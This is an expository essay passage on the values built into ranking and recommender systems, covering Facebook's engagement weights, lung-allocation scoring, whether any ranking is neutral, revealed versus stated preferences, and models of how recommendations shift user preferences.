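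One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the figure is self-reported and parties and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook. It is better evidence that the people who wrote the posts had noticed what the weights were.

The negativity began as a side effect, because the formula had no term for how hostile a party's posts were, but it later became part of a known tradeoff. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed that Facebook stop favouring posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Facebook had already done this for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said, "We wouldn't launch if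 there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Taken literally, that rule puts interactions ahead of any reduction in falsehood, however large. A separate internal plan, to remove the same boost from all posts in countries at risk of violence, included measuring misinformation and inflammatory content alongside "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". The people approving a change could therefore see its effects on both harm and growth, and had to decide how much of one to accept for the other.

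The weight of the angry reaction followed a similar course, falling from 5 likes in 2017 to 4 in 2018, 1.5 in 2020 and zero from September 2020, when "love" and "sad" were set to 2. By 2019 Facebook's researchers had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Employees disagreed about what this implied. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Facebook had to settle this disagreement about values by choosing a weight. The staff who proposed the final cut had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

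The angry reaction's direct effect on an average post was probably small. By one 2020 count, users clicked it 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. The effect was larger on posts where angry reactions were concentrated. Facebook had kept the weight to protect engagement, but after it cut the weight to zero, users' activity did not change, and they saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, according to Merrill and Oremus.

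Facebook gradually reduced its reliance on MSI. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits, and by then the company was already showing more recommended video in 11 countries. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. Meta, as the company is now called, says that Feed uses more than 100 prediction models, whose influence varies with the person and the post. One estimates whether the user's response will encourage the owner of a Page to share more, so the supply of future posts also counts in the ranking.

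Facebook's short-video service, Reels, now predicts how viewers would answer a survey question about how well a video matches their interests, and it includes that prediction in the video's score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test on more than 10 million users in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta also reports that every use of the new model improved its main measure of whether users keep coming back, so the test doesn't show what the company would have done if viewers had been happier but visited less.

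Some of the judgments used in ranking now come from another model. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a prediction of how informative a post is, which is based entirely on a language model's assessment of the post's quality. The language model's training and any instructions from Instagram determine what counts as "informative", so nobody at Instagram has to decide that for each post.

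### Lungs, routes and job applicants

Decision software that ranks people for scarce goods can state its values far more openly. From 2005 to 2023, hospitals in the United States offered donated lungs largely according to a score built from two predictions. One, W, was the number of days a patient would live during the next year without a transplant. The other, T, was the number of days the patient would live during the first year after one. The benefit of a transplant was T − W. The score then subtracted W again, to give extra priority to urgent cases:

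Score before rescaling = (T − W) − W = T − 2W

Suppose patient R would live 200 days without a transplant and 360 with one, and patient S would live 150 without and 280 with. R gains 160 days and S gains 130, so ranking by benefit alone would put R first. Subtracting the days without a transplant a second time gives R a score of −40 and S a score of −20, so S goes first because S is closer to death. A doctor who predicted every lifespan perfectly would still have to decide whether to subtract those days once or twice.

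In March 2023 a new score replaced this one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US system, had asked patients, clinicians and the public to compare the competing goals in pairs, and later to comment on a draft. The adopted score divided 100 points like this:

| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
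| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height or immune sensitivity that makes a match harder to find | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

The new score also counts survival over five years instead of one, which can favour patients whose advantage appears only after the first year. Some points are unrelated to predicted survival. Past donors get five points because they donated, and children get 20, nearly the maximum an adult can earn for urgency.

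Public debate gave people specific numbers to object to, such as the 20 points for youth, though it did not make those numbers correct. The network could also revise them when something went wrong. After the launch, patients with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, got transplants at a lower rate than before, so the network changed the blood-type points that September. The score ranks only patients whom a transplant centre has already accepted onto the waiting list, a limit that can't be seen from its weights.

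Public weighting of this kind is rare in recommender systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* sets out a process that begins after somebody has chosen which value to promote, and calls that choice a major open problem. Its own list of relevant values came partly from a workshop whose participants were almost all based in the United States. It mentions one ranking closer to the lung score, in which representatives of the people affected helped define the formula for matching supermarkets' surplus food with volunteer drivers and food banks.

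Most decision software leaves its values implicit. A route planner that minimises expected travel time, for example, treats each extra minute as equally bad, which is a judgment about risk that the driver never made. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, and another always takes 34. The planner recommends the first because its expected time is 33 minutes, but someone with a train to catch in 40 minutes should take the second. The planner also gives no weight to people who live along the road.

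The most important choice in building a hiring ranker is often what to predict, because that choice defines a good employee. An employer might train the ranker to predict which applicants recruiters will invite to interview, who will get good performance ratings, or who will still be in the job after two years. Predicting who will stay counts against people likely to leave to care for a relative and favours people who stay because they have no other offers, even though it sounds like the most objective target because the employer can check it against payroll records.

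### The claim that no ranking is neutral

Cases like these lead many people to say that no ranking is neutral. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People look at only some of the items, and mostly at those near the top.
2. Any order therefore gives some items more attention than others.
3. The operator could have used a different order, which would have favoured different items.
4. Choosing one order over another puts into effect a judgment of what matters.

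The first step holds for feeds and large shops, though not for a list of three items that all fit on the screen, and the next two steps follow easily. The fourth is doubtful. A directory that lists plumbers alphabetically helps those whose names begin with A, but it would be odd to say that it embeds a preference for such names. Somebody chose alphabetical order because it makes names easy to find, and the advantage is a side effect. The directory does embed the value of making names easy to find, but not a view about plumbers.

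A chronological feed, the usual candidate for a neutral one, favours recent posts and accounts that post often. Meta offers one on Facebook, in a separate tab that shows the newest posts first. If an account posts 19 times a day and a friend posts once, the account gets 95% of their combined places in the feed. Chronological order doesn't directly favour anger or a political party, but a party with the staff to post all day can still benefit.

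Random order still reflects a value judgement, because the operator has to decide what to randomise. Suppose one of two accounts writes 95% of the posts. Drawing posts at random gives that account 95% of the places on average, while drawing an author first and then one of that author's posts gives each account half. Both methods also treat a flood warning and a hoax about a flood alike. Sometimes equal treatment is the goal. Several US states rotate the order of candidates on ballots because the first name tends to gain a few votes, and that practice rests on the value judgement that elections should be fair.

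It makes more sense to ask whether a ranking is neutral about a particular thing than whether it is neutral overall. A ranking is neutral about party, for example, if changing only the party behind a post would not change its chances of appearing in a given position. Random order passes this test but fails others. No ranking is neutral about everything, at least where position matters, but it doesn't follow that every ranking is equally partisan, or that an operator who claims to take no side between parties is pretending.

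Defenders of chronological feeds can accept all this and reply that some rankings impose less than others. A newest-first feed applies one rule that users can state in a sentence, and what they see depends mostly on whom they choose to follow, whereas X's formula makes dozens of trade-offs for them. Simplicity isn't enough, though, since a feed that showed only the platform owner's posts would also have one simple rule. It matters more whether users can see the trade-offs and change or refuse them. For example, shoppers who sort lamps by price have chosen that standard, but they probably wouldn't know if the shop had sorted the lamps by its own profit.

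Operators have begun to offer more of this choice. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, says this works "within reason, of course". Choosing subjects is different from choosing weights. Someone who asks for more posts about sourdough, for example, has not said whether a heated argument about it should rank above a good recipe.

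Users can also feel in control when they are not. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites evidence that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, and that users may fail to notice the large effects of controls that work. The ranking that imposes least on users is not always the best one. The paper also raises the question of what a recommender should do when a user asks for dieting videos and it can infer that the user has an eating disorder. Showing the videos respects the request, but refusing may protect the user, so either choice requires the operator to judge what is good for that user.

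## Whether clicks and viewing time show what people want

Operators could avoid judging what is good for users if users' behaviour already showed what they wanted. The standard defence of engagement ranking relies on this idea:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Engagement records what they choose.
3. So a feed that maximises engagement gives people what they prefer.

Mark Zuckerberg said something close to this in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict children. He described his "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use a thing more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he didn't think it applied. He also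 called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal. In a separate deposition, he said time spent had been a major goal until about 2017 and that Meta had since focused on other metrics (Fortune, 2026).

Lanier's question shows a gap in the argument. Zuckerberg may well be right that value increases use, but if compulsion also increases it, a rise in use doesn't show which of the two caused it.

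### What a choice reveals

A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone chooses rather than what they say. The economist Paul Samuelson turned the idea into a test in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears has revealed a preference for apples, so she should not buy pears on another day when she could buy the same apples. If her receipts show no such reversals, either directly or through a chain of choices, some utility function fits everything she bought.

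If a preference is just a pattern in choices, "people choose what they prefer" is true by definition, but satisfying preferences then need not do people any good. A smoker who is trying to quit "prefers" each cigarette in this sense. If a preference is instead a disposition that lies behind choices, the claim can be false. Choices are good evidence of such a disposition only under certain conditions:

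- The chooser knows what the options are.
- The observer knows which options the chooser turned down.
- The choice follows the chooser's own ranking, not habit or impulse.
- The ranking stays the same while the observer collects the data.

All four are less likely to hold in a feed. Juan can't know what is behind a vague headline until he clicks on it. When he watches Saanvi's video to the end, he is choosing it over closing the app or scrolling to whatever might come next, not over the Milky Way article further down the feed, which he hasn't seen yet. His ranking may also shift if the recommendations change his tastes.

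Engagement also probably doesn't record choices in useful detail, since people click and watch for many reasons besides liking what they see. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness.

Feeds use many signals, including "Not interested" buttons, and together these are more informative than viewing time alone. But users' choices don't show how much each signal should count.

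### Two selves and one bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, though the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. Their mathematical model assumes that the platform, like this host, wants only to make users happy, so its conclusions don't depend on the platform being greedy.

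In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, but viewing each item means giving up something else the user could be doing, which is worth W. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, and the user still gives up W for each one. Whether or not the reflective self is still interested, after each item the impulsive self has a probability p of moving straight on to the next before the reflective self can stop it. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's "moreishness".

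If the user opens the app, the averages are:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wanted and the second covers the overrun. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average:

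| Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.9 nearly triples use but removes nine-tenths of the benefit. People running a platform who saw only the middle column would think it was doing well until the user suddenly quit. Engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is about 0.91 and the user's welfare is zero.

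This weakens the common fallback argument that people would leave if a feed were bad for them. In the model, people leave only once using the feed is worse for them than not using it. If someone keeps coming back, the visits are worth something to them, but the feed may still be much worse than it could be.

Use and welfare can also rise together. If the platform finds posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to 0.9 while p stays at 0, sessions double to ten items and welfare doubles to 20. But sessions also reach ten items if q stays at 0.8 and p rises to five-sixths, and welfare is then only 5, so session length alone doesn't show which change occurred.

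Engagement and welfare can conflict even when the impulsive self plays no part. With p at 0, a series of padded instructional videos with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 keeps people watching for ten items and gives them a welfare of 5, while better videos would have given them 10 in five items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever engagement and welfare conflict, the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or it holds interest for longer while being worth less per item, or both.

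They also prove that engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For instance, suppose p never exceeds 0.1 and v stays within 0.1 of 3. A user whose best possible session has five items and a welfare of about 10 then loses at most about 1.3 when the platform maximises engagement.

Some moreishness can raise welfare if moreish posts are also better. If v is 3 + p in the first example, welfare rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. Beyond that, welfare falls while engagement keeps rising.

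The model counts only the reflective self's welfare, an assumption that a defender of engagement ranking could reject. If the ninth silly video gives real pleasure, the overrun reduces welfare by less than W per item, and people may judge an idle evening too harshly in hindsight. On the other hand, the model favors platforms by assuming that the reflective self decides when to open the app and correctly predicts how the session will go, when many people open apps out of habit. The model shows that use and welfare can diverge, but finding out how often they do requires data.

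### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter.

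The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied within the newest-first feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Engagement feed minus newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
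| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, people wanted the ranked tweets a little more, which slightly favours the defence. But the ranking, which had learned from people's behaviour, barely beat newest-first order, which makes no attempt to pick good tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet it did little to increase how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw. On politics, the ranking did worse than newest-first order.

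Readers of the engagement feed felt more of every emotion measured, including sadness and anxiety. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that these readers would feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back.

The audit captured one moment in 2023, and X has changed its formula many times since. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The newest-first feed only partly reflects users' own choices, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

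Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly 20 tweets. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people less from those who disagree with them.

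This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without giving more space to the reader's own side. Participants also chose from only 20 tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking, so they may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

### Likes, replies and values

Some kinds of engagement seem to be better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked participants about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on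 a scale from −1 to 1. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). The feed could still match users' values overall, because the posts being ranked did.

The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), probably because people often reply to argue. X's ranking gives replies heavy weight, so people's arguments may be shaping what it shows them next. This explanation rests on thin evidence, 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

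A study of books gives the defence more support. In *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Doting (2026) trained four standard recommenders on data from Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. He inferred readers' values from the words in their reviews, and the values of the recommended books from their descriptions, then compared the order of ten values in each. The average correlation was 0.24, meaning about 62% of pairs of values came in the same order. The recommenders had no information about values, so this weak match must have come from readers' behaviour. When Doting trained one of the recommenders for longer on the same data, its correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

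However, part of the 0.24 match probably reflects values that most Goodreads reviewers share. The recommender with the lowest score still reached 0.13, even though it suggested less than 1% of the catalogue and gave nearly everybody the same few books. The method may also inflate the match, because people reviewing war novels will use words about war whatever they value.

Even taken at face value, the result applies better to books than to feeds. Choosing a book usually takes more thought than pausing on a post, and Doting counted a rating of four stars or more as a positive response, which is more like a stated opinion than a click. He himself considers the match too weak and argues that recommendations that depart from people's values can harm their well-being.

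### Why the heaviest users prefer the algorithm

Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26% in a 2026 poll, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users end up adapting to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, their approval is partly a product of the feed and can't independently confirm that the feed is good. A defender of engagement ranking can argue instead that the heaviest users know the product best and use it so much because it suits them.

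Both accounts predict the same figures, because a poll taken at one time can't show whether the liking or the heavy use came first. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people as their use changed, or assign feeds at random.

Age, rather than either account, might explain the pattern. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If younger people are also the heaviest users, the difference between heavy and light users may largely reflect their ages.

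Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, an older survey, respondents rated each kind of feed separately, and 76% called a chronological feed good while 48% said the same of an algorithmic one. Many people would apparently accept either, which a forced choice between the two would not show.

### The trouble with asking

Economists have usually trusted choices more than statements, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. People's answers may not predict what they do. Respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. If someone asks for foreign news in a survey but then clicks on football stories, the answer and the clicks don't show whether they were showing off or really want to read more foreign news but lack the willpower.

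Even sincere answers leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had listed with the categories they later clicked on. The lists included the user's most-read category 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the lists were shuffled between users. The lists were informative, but much of their success came from the popularity of a few categories. They also missed much of the variety in what people read. *Compass*, a 2026 paper on feeds that users can adjust, notes that people struggle to put their preferences into words accurately, and that some researchers have them point to example posts instead.

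Survey answers may not come from the reflective self in Kleinberg's model either. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions about some 20 tweets in a row, which does little to encourage reflection, and their answers favoured their own political side. An earlier study of Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may favour their own side in politics deliberately.

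The most practical objection is that operators have few survey answers, since people click constantly but seldom fill in surveys. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, suspected that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms. They may be right, but the shortage of answers would lead even a well-meaning operator to rely on clicks. Many platforms now train models to predict survey answers, as Facebook does for Reels. At a workshop described by Milli and her co-authors, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve retention.

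A platform can also use a small number of users' answers to check whether engagement is a good guide, without ranking by those answers directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing whether changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction, or asking people how long they had wanted to stay. If users in the earlier example wanted five items and viewed 14, the overrun of nine implies that p is 0.9, and the platform should stop treating long sessions as a good sign. But it shouldn't simply minimise regretted time, because that measure is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

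## How recommendations can change a person's preferences

Clicks and survey answers measure a person's current preferences, which past recommendations may have helped to form. Suppose folk music made up 60% of Juan's listening last spring and makes up 75% today. At least five different changes could explain this increase, though a music service might record it as a change of taste.

| What changed | What might have happened | A test |
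|---|---|---|
| The choice set | The home screen now offers more folk. | Bring back last spring's selection. His share of folk should drop at once. |
| A belief about an item | A high rating led him to expect a good album. | Correct the rating or let him hear the album. His choice should change, though his liking for what he hears doesn't. |
| A habit | He taps the folk playlist every morning without thinking. | Move the playlist and ask him to choose from a list. He should pick less folk but rate it as before. |
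| A taste or value | He enjoys folk more than he did. | Have him rate random, unlabelled songs in both periods. Folk should score higher, including songs the service never recommended. |
| The system's estimate | The service's profile of him has moved, but he hasn't. | Compare the profile's predictions with his ratings of random songs. The predictions should be wrong. |

A changed value would also affect what a person wants outside the app. If Juan now thinks that music ought to be played live, he may want the city to pay for concerts, regardless of what he streams at home.

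Even a real change of taste may have nothing to do with the service. Juan might have joined a folk choir, for example. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites psychological research showing that preferences shift with experience, social roles and life events. An induced preference shift is a change that would not have occurred under a different recommender, so detecting one requires a comparison group. Researchers would have to randomly assign similar listeners to another recommender and give both groups the same tests.

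Studies of "preference drift" often skip these steps. *MEMOIR* (2026) measured how Amazon reviewers' product categories and ratings varied over time and how many of their items were new to them, and concluded that changing preferences are "a dominant behavioral pattern". But purchases can change without tastes changing. A parent may buy a cot one year and a tricycle two years later because their child has grown, and few people buy the same novel twice. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) is more careful, tracking how the genres in simulated users' profiles change and calling this a shift in the representation of their taste.

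People's behaviour can change a lot while their tastes stay fixed. In the mathematical model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, better recommendations move viewers from a popular default to titles they would have liked best all along. *Stay or Stray* (2026) also treats tastes as fixed, but allows changes in how often mainstream and niche listeners visit. If niche listeners visit less often, the average listener's choices become more mainstream.

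Some simulations now partly separate users' preferences from other influences on their choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) keeps separate records of the items a user knows about, the user's preference for each and the system's score. These influences are harder to separate in field data. In a Spotify trial described in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), personalised recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own. A changed home screen can't fully explain this effect, but new knowledge or habit might.

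### How exposure affects liking

In the simplest case, a recommendation helps a person discover a taste they already had. Juan may have gone years without hearing any folk music, even though he would have enjoyed it. A recommendation could then correct his belief about his taste without changing the taste itself.

Liking can also grow with exposure even when there is little to learn. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for this "mere exposure" effect. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03. Much of the other research used material such as Japanese characters shown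 to people who didn't know Japanese, which controls for earlier exposure but isn't much like listening to music.

People can come to like something less after too much exposure to it, which psychologists call satiation. In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. The drop is large, but it happened in under a minute, so it is weak evidence about how people tire of a genre over years.

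Displayed ratings can change a person's judgment of an item without any extra exposure to it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers altered the predicted rating people saw. Raising it by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars, even when they had just watched the programme or heard the joke they were rating. It also increased what they would pay for a song by almost 20%. Lists of recommendations without ratings had no detectable effect.

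This anchoring can hide a system's errors. If Juan would have given an album three stars but the service predicts four, he may give it 3.35. The service then records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1 and learns from the distorted rating. Adomavicius and colleagues found little research on whether the effect lasts even a day, so anchoring may change the ratings people give more than their tastes.

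People also imitate each other. In the joke experiments, other users' average rating influenced people about as much as a personal prediction did, and showing both had no greater effect than showing one. Imitation can spread a recommender's influence to people who never use it, for instance if Juan's friends discover folk through the app and play it at dinner. Imitation doesn't necessarily broaden what people choose. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) compared cues from peers with algorithmic selection in an experiment and found that users in every group preferred repetitive and less varied articles.

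### A feedback loop in numbers

A small calculation shows how these channels could feed on each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real listener. Let x be the share of Juan's taste that is for folk, genre A, with the rest for genre B. The service chooses how much of his music will be folk:

Exposure = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Squaring the shares over-represents the favourite. A taste of 0.60 gives an exposure of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Real systems can also over-represent favourites. *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (2021) reports that models trained on uneven histories usually recommend too much from the already largest groups.

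Juan's taste then moves a fifth of the way towards what he hears:

New x = x + 0.2 × (exposure − x)

This is a simple form of the rule Curmei and colleagues use for mere exposure. The service learns his new taste perfectly, and the cycle repeats.

| Rounds completed | Folk's share of his taste | Folk's share of what he hears next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
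| 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A listener who starts at 0.51 takes 13 rounds to reach 0.60 and then follows the same path. One who starts at 0.49 ends up with almost nothing but genre B. Two people with nearly the same taste can therefore finish at opposite extremes, although the service is right about both of them in every round.

The drift comes from the over-representation. If exposure is proportional to taste, Juan hears 60% folk and his new taste is 0.60 + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.60) = 0.60, so nothing changes. Splitting exposure evenly between the genres would also change his taste, to 0.58, then 0.56, and eventually to about 0.50.

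Proportional exposure prevents drift only if each round contains the exact mix. If a round is a single song drawn at random with a 60% chance of being folk, the average taste across many listeners stays at 0.60, but each listener's taste moves up or down by chance. In the long run, about 60% of listeners end up close to pure folk and 40% close to pure genre B.

The result also depends on whether Juan's taste tends to return to its starting point. If it also moves a fifth of the way back towards its original 0.60 in each round, then under the squared exposure rule it settles at 0.75 instead of approaching 1. Psychologists call a return to a personal baseline hedonic adaptation. Whether tastes in music have such a baseline is an empirical question.

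This loop can change Juan's preferences even if the service doesn't plan ahead or aim to change them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that even myopic systems can cause systematic shifts in preferences, though a system that gains by causing them raises further problems.

### Models in which preferences run away

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Facebook employees, is the best-known analysis of such a loop. In the paper, preference amplification means that a user's interests narrow towards the recommended content. The main assumption, according to a summary on Facebook's research site, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), is that users have "a slight inclination" to reinforce their opinions.

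In the model, the system predicts the probability that a user will like each item. The true probability is a little higher than the prediction when the prediction is above 50%, and a little lower when it is below 50%. At the lowest sensitivity the researchers simulated, an item predicted to have a 62% chance of a like actually has about a 69% chance. Once the system corrects its prediction to 69%, the true probability is 75%, so each correction still leaves the prediction too low.

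Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items are varied enough, the system stops adjusting only when it predicts 50% for every item. Any initial preference, however small, moves it away from that point. In simulations that included real film and song ratings, the predictions drifted towards 0 or 1, and did so faster for more sensitive users. In one simulation, problematic videos made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, but the system still found them for users inclined to like them, and borderline material acted as a "bridge".

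The assumption can be tested, because it implies that predictions should be persistently too low for items people tend to like and too high for the rest. If predictions turned out to be calibrated, this form of amplification would not be happening. Bad calibration wouldn't prove that it is, since a model can be badly calibrated for many other reasons. Curmei and colleagues also object to the assumption that the system's estimates directly affect the user's true preferences. Juan never sees his estimate, so it should affect him only through the songs the service plays.

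Facebook also ran a three-week trial on people whose video feeds contained a lot of mild nudity. For 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. They saw fewer of these videos than a control group of the same size and interacted up to 2% more with content overall. The feed had probably been showing them more of these videos than they wanted. The trial isn't evidence that their tastes had changed, because it didn't measure tastes, and a wrong estimate of what they wanted would explain the result just as well.

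An earlier DeepMind model treats narrower exposure and changed interest as separate effects. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume that each response to an item moves the user's interest in it by a fixed step. Interest then becomes extreme even if the system picks items at random, though slowly. It became extreme faster with recommenders that had perfect information about the user's interests than with ones that had to learn them. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reached a similar conclusion about opinions on news. More effective recommenders influenced opinions more, and adding randomness reduced that influence.

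Curmei and colleagues point out that it is implausible for interest to grow without limit. The satiation experiments suggest that people's liking often levels off or falls after many repetitions.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) limits a user's affinity for an item to between −1 and 1 but still finds strong effects. In its model, users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. If a user's affinity for an item starts at 0.1 and the system recommends it repeatedly, a step size of 0.2 raises the affinity to 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.97 after twenty. A system could therefore earn high ratings by repeatedly recommending something the user mildly likes, without finding out what the user likes best.

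People often tire of songs they hear too much, which is some evidence against this, and Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom would work in the opposite direction. They also show that if the catalogue is rich enough, a system that knows a user's preferences can choose a mix that leaves them nearly unchanged, as proportional exposure did for Juan.

The disagreement between these models is largely about psychology, and data could help settle it. If mere exposure dominates, Curmei and colleagues predict that ratings will stay fairly steady as the recommended content changes. If people respond mainly to whether an item is better or worse than they expected, ratings should swing up and down. They derived these patterns from simulations and did not test them on a working platform.

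### Users who resist

In most of these models, users accept any change the recommendations cause in their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, instead consider users who notice their opinions changing and respond by clicking less.

Suppose Juan's opinion on an issue starts at 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. Each time he clicks, his new opinion is a weighted average of his original opinion (40%), his current opinion (30%) and the content (30%). The weights are invented, and the example leaves out his friends' influence. If he always clicks, his opinion settles at about 0.43. If he instead halves his chance of clicking whenever his opinion is at least 0.2 from where it began, he clicks less and less often and his opinion returns towards 0.

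Juan's friends make it harder for him to resist. In the full model, people influence each other whether or not they click, so the platform can still influence Juan through friends who keep clicking. By resisting, he also misses content he would have enjoyed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that resistance is worthwhile if he cares enough about keeping his original opinion. Someone who reads the news to learn might not care enough.

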